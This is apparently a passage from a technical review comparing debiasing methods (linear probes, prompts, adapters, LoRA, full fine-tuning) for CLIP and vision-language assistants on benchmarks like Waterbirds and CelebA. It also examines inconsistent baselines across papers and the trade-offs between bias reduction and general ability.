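PPA adds the scores because, for a linear model, this is the same as adding the groups' weight vectors, which leaves one vector per class. This simplification seems to do little harm on these benchmarks. With true group labels, PPA's probe scored 86.8% on the worst group in Waterbirds. A probe that Kim and colleagues trained on balanced groups, with GroupCoOp's rule for choosing the class, scored 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

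### Three families under one loss

Zhu and colleagues applied this loss to a linear probe, CoOp prompts and an adapter, all on the same frozen encoders. The probe has one weight vector per group, and the prompt version has 16 trainable vectors per group. The adapter version passes both the image and the text embeddings through small two-layer networks. On ResNet-50 with four groups, that comes to roughly 4,000, 33,000 and 524,000 trained parameters. These are the worst-group accuracies on ResNet-50, with averages in brackets:

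| Benchmark and model | Ordinary training | PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, linear probe | 7.9 (93.5) | 84.3 (88.3) |
| Waterbirds, CoOp | 61.7 (96.2) | 83.0 (87.6) |
| Waterbirds, adapter | 61.4 (96.7) | 78.2 (91.8) |
| CelebA, linear probe | 11.9 (94.7) | 91.1 (92.1) |
| CelebA, CoOp | 35.0 (94.8) | 90.0 (92.2) |
| CelebA, adapter | 60.6 (94.4) | 91.5 (92.5) |
| MetaShift, linear probe | 75.4 (94.4) | 90.8 (94.7) |
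| MetaShift, CoOp | 75.4 (92.8) | 89.0 (93.3) |
| MetaShift, adapter | 84.6 (93.9) | 87.7 (93.4) |

On CelebA, the three models differ by up to 49 points under ordinary training but by at most 1.5 points under PPA. The 1.5-point gap amounts to fewer than three of the 180 images of blond men in the test set, and the 3.1-point spread on MetaShift amounts to two images of cats.

The ordinary-training column probably exaggerates how much the families differ under that loss. The probe's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, including the averages, match to the decimal those Zhang and Ré published three years earlier, so Zhu and colleagues most likely copied them. Kim and colleagues report their own runs for all three families on ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the probe scored 61.2%, the adapter 63.0% and CoOp 63.4%. On CelebA, the probe scored 44.6%, the adapter 41.9% and CoOp 44.3%, so all three did about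 equally badly on blond men. With ViT-L/14, the probe fell behind on Waterbirds, scoring 65.4% while the adapter and CoOp scored about 76%.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ViT-L/14:

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary training | PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, linear probe | 65.9 (97.6) | 87.2 (94.6) |
| Waterbirds, CoOp | 74.0 (97.3) | 87.4 (94.1) |
| Waterbirds, adapter | 79.3 (97.8) | 83.3 (95.8) |
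| CelebA, linear probe | 28.3 (94.7) | 90.4 (91.0) |
| CelebA, CoOp | 26.7 (94.6) | 85.6 (88.3) |
| CelebA, adapter | 54.4 (94.5) | 88.3 (91.7) |
| MetaShift, linear probe | 84.6 (96.7) | 94.8 (96.8) |
| MetaShift, CoOp | 91.9 (96.9) | 93.7 (96.4) |
| MetaShift, adapter | 90.6 (95.5) | 92.3 (96.4) |

Here too, PPA narrows the spread between families on all three datasets, to between 2.5 and 4.8 points. The largest remaining difference on CelebA, between the probe and CoOp, corresponds to about nine faces.

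Waterbirds is the exception. The adapter's worst-group accuracy there is lower than that of the probe and CoOp with both encoders, and on ResNet-50 it is 6.1 points behind the probe. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so sampling noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Part of the gap could come from a different balance between the groups, since the adapter's average accuracy is higher. Zhu and colleagues used $\tau = 1.2$ on Waterbirds. Lowering it to 1 gives the probe a worst-group accuracy of 82.7%, still 4.5 points above the adapter's, and an average of 91.3%, almost the same as the adapter's.

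Overfitting seems a more likely explanation, although Zhu and colleagues do not test it. The adapter has 128 times as many parameters as the probe, and the worst group has only 56 training images. If the adapter classifies all 56 correctly by a wide margin, the offsets stop affecting it, much as GroupDRO stops helping a network that has memorised its training set.

Changing the loss affects worst-group accuracy far more than changing the family. When Zhu and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 probe to predict the guessed groups without the offsets, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% on Waterbirds, 29.4% on CelebA and 86.2% on MetaShift. Adding the offsets raised it by 29.9, 61.7 and 4.6 points respectively. Under the full loss, switching to another family never raised it by more than half a point on this encoder.

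In an appendix table, Zhu and colleagues also report full fine-tuning under the PPA loss. It scored 83.7% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 89.5% on MetaShift, against 84.3%, 91.1% and 90.8% for the linear probe. On these figures, retraining all of CLIP brought no consistent gain. But the paper gives no separate settings for the run and says elsewhere that the backbone is frozen for all models, so it is unclear which weights were trained. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

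### What balancing, group targets and prompts each add

Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an ablation of GroupCoOp. They started with a linear probe on frozen ResNet-50 embeddings with upsampling, which repeats images from small groups. They then made the probe predict groups instead of classes, and finally replaced it with prompts. The table also includes the ordinary probe from their main results.

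| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ordinary training | 61.2 | 44.6 | 53.3 |
| Linear probe, upsampling | 81.3 | 88.1 | 69.3 |
| Linear probe, upsampling, predicts groups | 84.7 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Prompts, upsampling, predicts groups (GroupCoOp) | 84.9 | 90.3 | 76.0 |

On CelebA, upsampling added 43.5 points, predicting groups added 1.9 and prompts added 0.3. Prompts added 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on Living-17. GroupCoOp's standard deviation over three runs is between 1 and 2 points on these datasets, so the gain from prompts is well within the noise, though Kim and colleagues count it as an improvement.

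The large first step on Living-17 is less certain. Zhang and Ré report the same figures for the ordinary probe, 53.3% and an average of 90.8%, so the two probes may differ in training settings as well as sampling.

Training models to predict groups is not enough to make the families agree. In another test, Kim and colleagues trained models on the true group labels but otherwise in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds the probe rose to 69.6% and the adapter to 81.0%, and on CelebA they rose to 62.8% and 78.9%. The adapter therefore led by 11 to 16 points under a loss that distinguishes the groups but still gives the large ones most of the weight. One possible reason is that the adapter's decision boundary can curve to fit a few rare images without misclassifying many common ones, while a linear probe has to sacrifice accuracy on one or the other. Balancing the groups removes most of that conflict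 for the probe.

The same paper includes a simpler baseline, which averages the image embeddings of each group and assigns a new image to the nearest average. Without gradient training, it scored 70.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 71.0% in CelebA, compared with 33.6% and 6.1% when it used one average per class. The gain from representing each group separately does not depend on prompts, adapters or any other trained module.

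### LoRA against full fine-tuning

All the models above keep the encoder frozen, except perhaps the one fine-tuned model. LoRA and full fine-tuning both change the encoder, but LoRA's low-rank update has less capacity. Pruning a network or adding noise during training for privacy also limits what the network can fit, and earlier studies found that either can reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Ding and colleagues tested whether LoRA has the same effect on accuracy.

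"On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models" compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image classifiers, ViT-Base and Swin-v2-Large, and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. None of the four is a vision-language model. The study trained the image classifiers to predict gender and age from photographs of faces, and compared their accuracy between races. It trained the language models on hate-speech detection, translation and review text. Where necessary, it raised LoRA's rank to match the overall performance of full fine-tuning, because a weaker model could look less fair simply by being worse.

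LoRA and full fine-tuning showed no consistent difference in fairness. With ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at guessing the ages of Black people, the worst-served group. It also had a larger equalised odds difference for gender, meaning its true and false positive rates varied more between races. Both gaps disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, the stronger base model. Even on ViT-Base, LoRA looked no worse on gender by demographic parity, which only compares how often the model predicts "female" for each race.

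The rank hardly mattered either. On the gender task, Ding and colleagues varied it up to 768, the full width of ViT-Base, and neither the groups' accuracies nor the equalised odds difference changed consistently with it.

These experiments are better evidence about capacity than about shortcuts. Race does not reveal a person's gender, so the face data contain nothing like the background in Waterbirds, and both methods used the ordinary loss. The task that comes closest to testing a shortcut is translation from Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, into English. When the training pairs used stereotyped pronouns, the models learned the stereotypes with both methods. Mistral was about equally biased with both, and Llama-2 was less biased with LoRA.

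Ding and colleagues add that their null result does not prove that LoRA is fair, and that dividing people into groups differently, such as by race and religion together, might change it. Bias in assistants is also difficult to measure. When they asked Llama-2 yes-or-no questions about the gender of 50,000 reviewers, the fully fine-tuned model answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time and the LoRA model answered "No" 99% of the time. Rewording the question so that "yes" meant the other gender did not change this. Counting answers would have shown a large difference in gender bias between the two methods, although each model was giving almost the same answer every time, whichever gender it meant.

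### The same fairness penalty on both

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, come closer to the question here, because they test CLIP and apply one fairness loss to both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their loss adds a penalty for differences between groups:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{g}\Big(L_g(\theta) - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'} L_{g'}(\theta)\Big)^2$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, $|G|$ is the number of groups and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 for each combination of model, dataset and method.

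The groups in this formula are the classes. On Waterbirds, the penalty compares all waterbirds with all landbirds, so it cannot detect the background shortcut. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on every bird with its usual background and 2.0 on every bird with the unusual one. Since about 5% of each class has the unusual background, the average loss is 0.196 for waterbirds and 0.195 for landbirds, and the penalty is almost zero. If the groups were the four combinations of bird type and background, the same losses would give a penalty of $3.61\lambda$.

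The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, with standard deviations over three runs. The recall column gives the lower recall of the two classes, where recall is the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. The next column gives the difference in recall between backgrounds. The last column is calculated from those two, as explained below.

| Method | Accuracy | Lowest class recall | Difference between backgrounds | Waterbirds on land |
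|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 93.8 ± 0.8 | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 43.9 ± 1.9 | 52.1 |
| LoRA with penalty | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.4 | 57.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 4.8 | 46.6 ± 9.8 | 48.4 |
| Full fine-tuning with penalty | 92.2 ± 1.4 | 71.6 ± 4.6 | 47.9 ± 7.7 | 47.6 |

Sukumaran and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, but it can be calculated from their figures if waterbirds are the worse class and half of them are on each background. With the penalty, LoRA labels 76.3% of waterbirds correctly overall, and its recall is 37.8 points higher on water than on land. Its recall would then be 95.2% on water and 57.4% on land, the worst group. The even split looks safe because the recalls match averages of three runs on 266 waterbirds, and the differences fit 133 birds on each background, as in the standard validation set. The scores therefore seem to come from the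 validation images, although the paper describes a separate test set. If the same images were also used to choose the models, the scores are somewhat optimistic.

The class penalty raised LoRA's worst-group accuracy by about 5 points and had no effect on full fine-tuning. All four results are poor. LoRA with the penalty only about matched the ordinary linear probe that Zhu and colleagues trained on a CLIP of the same size. That probe got 56.8%, and their PPA probe got 83.5%.

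The methods were closer on GeoDE, a set of photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. CLIP's accuracy was between 97.4% and 97.6% in all four versions. The lowest F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for any class was 87.2% with LoRA and 88.3% with full fine-tuning. With the penalty, the scores were 88.9% and 88.1%, respectively.

The differences are larger for the two models without a text encoder. By the same calculation, DINO, a self-supervised image model, gets 65.7% on waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset with LoRA and 44.1% with full fine-tuning. A supervised ViT-B/16 gets 70.2% and 60.7%. Both methods minimise the ordinary loss in these runs, so the choice of family changed worst-group accuracy by 10 to 22 points. Training all 86 million weights on 4,795 images may have caused overfitting or damaged the pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues'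 theory of feature distortion predicts. LoRA also does better with CLIP, but only by 4 points, and the fine-tuning runs varied a lot.

The missing experiment would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on CLIP, using a loss that balances the real groups. The variance penalty would work as that loss if it compared the four groups instead of the two classes.

### Why published baselines disagree

Without controlled experiments, readers tend to compare methods across papers. The table shows how much results for the same baseline can vary between papers. Each entry is worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

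| Baseline | Zhang and Ré | Zhu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 7.9 (93.5) | 7.9 (93.5) | 7.9 (93.5) | 61.2 (96.4) |
| Linear probe, CelebA, ResNet-50 | 11.9 (94.7) | 11.9 (94.7) | 11.9 (94.7) | 44.6 (95.4) |
| Zero-shot, Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 (92.2) | 54.2 (92.4) | 40.0 (77.0) | 36.6 (92.2) |
| Zero-shot, CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 (71.9) | 27.0 (85.9) | 82.9 (85.8) | 62.1 (71.9) |
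| CoOp, Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | not reported | 74.0 (97.3) | 58.4 (90.8) | 76.8 (97.2) |

Three papers report 7.9% for the linear probe, but two of them almost certainly copied the result, since independent runs with different settings would not match to the decimal on both datasets and both measures. The figure also looks wrong as a measure of what a probe can do. One paper that lists 7.9% for ResNet-50 also reports that ordinary probes scored 62.9% on ResNet-101, 56.8% on ViT-B/32 and 66.5% on ViT-B/16.

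Training settings are the likely cause. A probe on embeddings of length one learns slowly at a small learning rate, and if training stops early it will have learned only the strongest pattern in the data, which on Waterbirds is the background. Something similar may have happened to Jiang and colleagues on MetaShift. Their ResNet-50 probe scored 23.1% on the worst group and 71.6% on average, while Zhu and colleagues list 75.4% and 94.4%. Classifying by scene alone would give an average of about 70%, close to the 71.6% from Jiang and colleagues.

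The size of an improvement depends on the baseline. PPA's probe beats an ordinary probe on Waterbirds by 76 points if the ordinary probe scores 7.9%, and by 23 points if it scores 61.2%.

Zero-shot scores for CelebA with ViT-L/14 range from 27.0% to 82.9%, even though they should be easier to reproduce because nothing is trained. The wording of the prompts is probably responsible. Zhu and colleagues use "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" and the same phrase with "non-blond hair", which differ only by a prefix. With two classes, changing the wording acts much like changing the threshold, because it moves many borderline faces from one label to the other at once.

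The average accuracies suggest that the two papers' zero-shot models may fail on different groups. Only 14.9% of the CelebA training images show blond people, so a model that called nobody blond would average 85.1%. The zero-shot model with 27.0% worst-group accuracy averages 85.9%, which suggests that it rarely answers "blond" and fails on blond men. The model with 62.1% averages only 71.9%. Even if it got every blond person wrong, it would have to mislabel at least 15% of the others to average that low, so its worst group may well be people with dark hair. PPA's 90.4% on this benchmark is 63 points above one published zero-shot score and 7.5 points above another.

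Jiang and colleagues also appear to compute the average differently. Their CoOp averages 90.8% on Waterbirds, while the other two papers report about 97%. Counting each test image once would explain a lower figure, because half of the test images show a bird on its unusual background. If they did this, their column for the gap between average and worst-group accuracy mixes two definitions, because the table also contains the copied probe, whose average weights the groups by their training shares.

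Copying also caused errors in the same table's row for CFR, the method that fine-tunes CLIP's projection layers. The ViT-L/14 scores are the ones published for CFR, but the ResNet-50 scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are the ones that Kim and colleagues list for FairerCLIP. This makes CFR look almost 8 points better on CelebA than in its own paper.

The results table in Zhao and colleagues' paper on D2CP mixes scores from different encoders for the same method. For PPA, it gives 87.2% on Waterbirds, from ViT-L/14, and 91.1% on CelebA, from ResNet-50. The contrastive adapter's scores, 86.9% and 90.0%, are mixed in the same way, so no single model achieved either pair. This favours the older methods over D2CP, but it also makes it easy to miss that D2CP runs on a third encoder, a ViT-B/16 with no text encoder. D2CP leads PPA on CelebA by 0.7 points, or about one more blond man classified correctly.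 The table leaves PPA's MetaShift score blank, although PPA reached 94.8% there and D2CP reached 82.2%. Those two scores aren't comparable either, since Zhao and colleagues trained D2CP on 2,276 images and Zhu and colleagues trained PPA on 1,820.

Results from two papers that use the same family, objective and encoder can differ by more than results from different families. For GroupDRO applied to text prompts on ResNet-50 with true group labels, Phan and colleagues report 76.7% on Waterbirds, while Jiang and colleagues report 83.7%. That seven-point difference is larger than any between the three families under PPA.

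### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would compare the families using the same starting encoder weights, class descriptions, training and test images, group labels and formula for the average, and would rerun every baseline. Each of the papers above meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

Hyperparameter tuning is hard to equalise across families. Zhu and colleagues used the same initial learning rate, 0.0002, for all their models, which may suit a prompt better than a probe. Kim and colleagues found that the best rate for a single method was 0.0002 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on MetaShift, 2,500 times as high. Full fine-tuning is at least as sensitive to tuning choices, since Mrabah and colleagues found that it did well with plain SGD and badly with Adam. A fair comparison should give each family its own hyperparameter search, with the same number of trials and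 the same validation images.

Small test sets also limit what these comparisons can show. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so accuracy on that group has a standard error of 2.2 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 3,600 blond men, although comparing two models on the same faces needs fewer. Repeated runs do not solve this, because they measure the variation from training and reuse the same test images.

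Comparing probes, prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning under two losses, with ten settings per combination and three runs per setting, would take 240 runs per benchmark. The 180 runs for probes, prompts and adapters can use saved image embeddings, so each would take only a few minutes to half an hour on Waterbirds. The 60 full fine-tuning runs need the encoder at every step, which may be why so few papers include them.

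## Which methods lower average accuracy or general ability?

Debiasing can lower a model's accuracy on the target task and weaken unrelated abilities. In CLIP classification, most methods that raise worst-group accuracy on a heavily skewed dataset lower average accuracy. The size of the drop usually depends more on the training loss and the encoder than on whether the method trains prompts or adapters. Losses of general ability matter most in assistants, where one model has to answer every kind of question. In assistants, soft prompts reduced general ability far more than LoRA or full fine-tuning did.

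### Why average accuracy falls

A shortcut is useful evidence as long as new images are as skewed as the training set. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 among pictures with a land background. If one such picture is blurred and the bird's shape alone makes "waterbird" three times as likely as "landbird", the overall odds still favour "landbird" by about 21 to 1. A classifier that minimises average error therefore answers "landbird" and is right on about 95% of such pictures. A classifier that treats the four combinations of bird and background as equally common answers "waterbird" and is wrong on the same 95%.

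Most of the extra errors fall on the common groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water have 95% of the weight in average accuracy, so the average cannot fall far unless the model misclassifies more of them. On ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues' ordinary linear probe averaged 96.4%, while the probe Zhu and colleagues trained with their PPA loss averaged 88.3%, with more than three times the error rate.

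How much a drop in average accuracy matters depends on the images the model will be used on. In an invented example, an ordinary model gets 99% on common groups and 65% on rare ones, while a debiased model gets 89% on all of them. If rare groups are 5% of the images, the ordinary model averages 97.3% and the debiased one 89%. The averages are equal when rare groups make up about 29% of the images. Above that share, the debiased model is more accurate both on average and on the rare groups.

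### How hard to push

PPA has a setting, $\tau$, that controls how strongly the loss compensates for group size. Zhu and colleagues varied it on ResNet-50 from 0, which is ordinary cross-entropy over the groups, to 2. Average accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while worst-group accuracy peaked at a $\tau$ of 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift. In their theory, a $\tau$ of exactly 1 minimizes the average of the groups' error rates, which is not quite the same as minimizing the worst group's error.

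Raising $\tau$ past the peak in worst-group accuracy lowers both worst-group and average accuracy. Just below the peak, a small gain for the worst group can come with a larger loss in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 1.2 improved worst-group accuracy from 82.7% to 84.3%, or about ten of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, but lowered average accuracy from 91.3% to 88.3%. The offsets for the largest and smallest groups differ by $4.13\tau$, so the increase multiplies the odds of "waterbird on land" against "landbird on land" by $e^{0.83} \approx 2.3$, on top of the full correction for group size. A developer who chooses settings by worst-group accuracy alone will pick 1.2, though 1.0 may well give the more useful model.

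An ordinarily trained model can reach many points on the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy without retraining. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) does this by multiplying each class's score by a factor after training. Suppose a CelebA model gives a blond man a score of 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "not blond". Tripling every "blond" score makes it 0.9 against 0.7, and the model labels him correctly. But the model also labels as blond every dark-haired person with the same scores, so average accuracy falls. On CelebA, varying the factor over a wide range traced out this trade-off from a single model.

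A class-wide factor should help less on Waterbirds, where the rare groups belong to different classes. Raising the score for "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water. Choosing the factor that works best for the worst group also requires group labels on validation images.

Higher worst-group accuracy is weak evidence of a better method if it was gained by lowering average accuracy. On CelebA with ResNet-50, PPA's adapter beat the contrastive adapter on both measures. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter was 5.5 points better on the worst group and 2.4 points worse on average, so the two methods may have similar trade-offs between the measures and differ only in how far they favor the worst group.

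### Drops in average accuracy by family

For each debiasing method, the table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, from ordinary training of the same kind of component in the same paper.

| Component and method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, PPA | −5.2 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Prompts, PPA | −8.6 | −2.6 | −3.2 | −6.3 |
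| Prompts, GroupCoOp | −9.6 | −3.0 | −6.5 | −3.8 |
| Adapter, PPA | −4.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Adapter, contrastive | −6.6 | −3.5 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Projection layers, CFR | −16.5 | −12.8 | −0.8 | −6.5 |

On CelebA with ResNet-50, average accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points for the probe, prompts and adapters, whichever loss function they used. Under PPA, the adapter had the smallest drop in every column. On Waterbirds this is at least partly because it also improved worst-group accuracy less. The probe's 5.2-point drop on Waterbirds is probably an underestimate, because it is measured from the poorly trained probe with 7.9% worst-group accuracy. Measured from Kim and colleagues' probe, the drop is 8.1 points.

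Training projection layers on ResNet-50 is the exception. On Waterbirds, CFR, the method of You and colleagues, lowered average accuracy by 16.5 points, and the four other objectives that Yang, Nushi and colleagues tried on the same layers lowered it by 9 to 12 points. The losses were small with ViT-L/14, so the larger losses on ResNet-50 seem to come from training its much larger projection layer on a small dataset. The objective also matters, since Yang and colleagues' method reached about the same worst-group accuracy as CFR with average accuracy 5.6 points higher.

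There is little evidence on full fine-tuning. The run that Zhu and colleagues call full fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds, 93.2% on CelebA and 95.2% on MetaShift, which is 0.5 to 1.5 points above the linear probe. It is unclear from their paper which weights that run trained.

Zhu and colleagues report that PPA lowers average accuracy by 1.8 points with ViT-L/14, which matches the mean drop over four benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed on two of them, Living-17 (down 0.5 points) and MetaShift (up 0.1), which had no strong shortcut for debiasing to remove.

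On MetaShift with ResNet-50, however, nine of the debiasing methods in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, including GroupDRO, JTT, DFR and CFR, did worse than CLIP with no further training. Zero-shot CLIP had an average accuracy of 95.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.2%. The nine methods were 5.6 to 9.9 points lower on average accuracy and 3.0 to 9.3 points lower on worst-group accuracy. Some of these scores may come from other papers with different set-ups, but losses on both measures look more like damage from training on 1,820 images than a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy.

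### What happens outside the task

With CLIP, a developer can often avoid side effects by using a trained module, such as a prompt or probe for hair colour, only for the task it was trained on. The model is then unchanged for every other task. The risk is greater when the module is used for all queries or when fine-tuning distorts the encoder's own features. The vectors of Berg and colleagues, which are used for all queries, lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 1%.

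An assistant has to keep its debiasing on all the time, because any question about a person might invite a stereotype. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* has the most direct comparison of what this costs. The researchers tried to debias five of the 22 assistants they had tested: LLaVA-1.5-13B, two versions of LLaVA-1.6, MobileVLM-7B and InternVL2-8B. On the yes, no or unsure questions described earlier, training minimised

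$$|p(\text{yes}) - 0.5| + |p(\text{no}) - 0.5|$$

The target was 0.5 because a loss that only lowered both probabilities would reward an assistant for ignoring the instructions.

Three of the methods used this loss directly:

- Full fine-tuning updated every transformer layer of the language model.
- LoRA added rank-128 updates to all the linear layers in those transformer layers.
- Prompt tuning put 20 trainable vectors before the image and the question.

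Pruning used the loss to find and remove parts of the network that mattered for bias but not for the MME benchmark. The last method only added a written instruction, such as a reminder not to judge people by race, gender or age. The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, with different question wordings and images.

The bias columns use the score described earlier, where lower is better. The other columns show results on general image benchmarks, as scores for the original models and percentage changes for the rest. All figures are averages over the five assistants.

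| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MME | MMBench | Seed-Bench-2 | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1,774 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Written instruction | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −3% | −11% | −4% | −11% |
| Soft prompt | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −57% | −59% | −22% | −2% |
| Pruning, 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −17% | −35% | −19% | −32% |
| Pruning, 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −51% | −92% | −73% | −58% |
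| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −17% | −24% | −14% | +23% |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −14% | −10% | −5% | +2% |

The researchers recommend full fine-tuning for strong debiasing and LoRA for more cautious debiasing. That is a fair reading of the table, but they ran each method at only one strength. LoRA used the same learning rate and step limit as full fine-tuning, so it may have preserved more ability only because it changed the model less. A sweep of strengths like the one for PPA would show whether LoRA loses less ability for the same reduction in bias.

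The effects also varied widely between assistants, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning halved the biased traits in InternVL2-8B, the strongest and most biased of the five, and almost eliminated its biased skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, both methods increased bias, full fine-tuning more than LoRA. The researchers suggest that the training was too aggressive for a model with little bias to remove.

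The 23% rise on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, is probably not a real improvement in ability. The score went from 0.26 to 0.31, or about nine more correct answers out of 150. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so the original assistants scored close to chance. Scores that low have little room to fall, which probably explains why soft prompts appear to lower them by only 2%.

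### Did the soft prompt remove bias or the ability to answer?

Much of the soft prompts' effect was probably a loss of ability. They lowered the average score on MME from 1,774 to 762 out of 2,800. MME asks two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so always answering "yes" scores 700 and random guessing scores about 1,050. The soft prompts were trained to make "yes" and "no" equally likely whenever they precede a question, and nothing in the loss limited this to questions about stereotypes.

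The example answers support this. After tuning, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B spread its probability almost evenly over all three options. The loss is zero only if "unsure" gets no probability, and an even three-way split has a loss of 0.33. Training shuffled the order of the options, and the researchers think the model learned to treat the letters A, B and C as equally likely, whatever they stood for. This happened with full fine-tuning and LoRA too, so some of their measured debiasing may be a weaker form of the same effect.

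The bias score cannot detect this failure, because an assistant that ignores the picture gives men and women the same probability of "yes" and gets a perfect score of zero. Berg and colleagues faced the same problem with CLIP and added a second loss to keep the model useful, but the assistants were debiased without one. Before debiasing, the assistants identified a person's gender with at least 94% accuracy and usually recognised occupations. Repeating those tests afterwards would help show whether debiasing had reduced stereotyping or made the assistants worse at using the picture.

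The assistants with soft prompts scored about as badly on MME and Seed-Bench-2 as a model that probably couldn't use the image. That model comes from *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, which edits the output of the image encoder. One version of the edit pushed the edited units to negative values in InternVL2-8B. The model's MME score fell from 2,184 to 748 and stayed there at almost every strength of the edit, which suggests that its answers no longer depended on the image. It still scored 0.33 on MMMU and 0.38 on Seed-Bench-2. The assistants with soft prompts averaged 762 on MME and 0.39 on Seed-Bench-2, though the two experiments used different sets of models.

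### The opposite ranking in language models

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, found that soft prompts hardly changed bias against LGBTQIA+ people in three text-only language models. They measured bias with pairs of hostile sentences that differ only in the identity term. A score of 50 means the model rates both versions equally likely, and higher scores mean it rates the hostile sentence more likely when it is about the queer identity.

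Researchers trained LoRA, which changed about 0.04% of the weights, on 3.1 million sentences from news articles about queer people. They also tuned soft prompts of ten vectors on the same text. The table gives the average scores for gender-identity terms.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 75.9 |

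LoRA lowered the score by 37 points on average, which the paper gives as nearly 40. This overstates the reduction in bias, because LoRA pushed Gemma far past the neutral score of 50. Gemma's score went from 25 points above neutral to 29 points below, which left it slightly more biased than before, in the other direction. Averaged over the three models, the distance from neutral fell by 14 points, from 29 to 15. The paper also says soft prompts moved average scores by up to 9 points, though its table shows less than 5.

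The training objectives probably explain why the two studies rank the methods differently. The assistant study trained models to be indifferent between two answers, and 20 vectors in front of every question are enough to disrupt how a model answers. *PRIDE* trained models to predict ordinary news text, so bias fell only if the models learned new associations, and ten vectors were poor at teaching them. Menke and Hagendorff also did not tune the settings, and they stopped training the soft prompts early when they reached a plateau. They report no test of general ability, so LoRA's effect on it in their experiment is unknown.

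### Newer results on assistants

*Interpretable Debiasing* also compared the same five kinds of method on assistants, using a score that rises as bias falls and drops as general performance falls. Soft prompts scored lowest, at 0.92. Full fine-tuning scored 1.29 and LoRA 1.30, below written instructions at 1.35 and light pruning (5%) at 1.53. The paper's own method scored highest, at 1.54 to 1.60. These results contradict the earlier advice to fine-tune, but the ranking depends on how the score weighs bias against general performance, and a method that barely lowers general performance can rank well without reducing bias much.

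The paper's sweep of its own method is more informative. The method passes the image encoder's output through a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that represents the output with many units, only a few of which are active at a time. It then sets the units associated with a gender to zero and mixes the result with the original output in proportion $\alpha$. ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

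| $\alpha$ | CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNette | CLIP, gender MaxSkew@1000 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MME | LLaVA, share of biased items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.188 | 1,440 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 0.162 | 1,496 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 0.142 | 1,454 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 0.117 | 1,360 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% | 0.106 | 1,152 | 0.41 |

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 made LLaVA less biased without lowering its MME score. Above 0.6, its ability fell quickly while its bias fell little further. InternVL2-8B lost ability earlier, with its MME reasoning score down 11% at $\alpha = 0.6$.

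On CLIP, even the reduction in skew may come mostly from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder, which loses some information of every kind, rather than from removing gender. At $\alpha = 1$, zeroing randomly chosen units gave almost the same skew (0.106) as zeroing the gender units (0.105).

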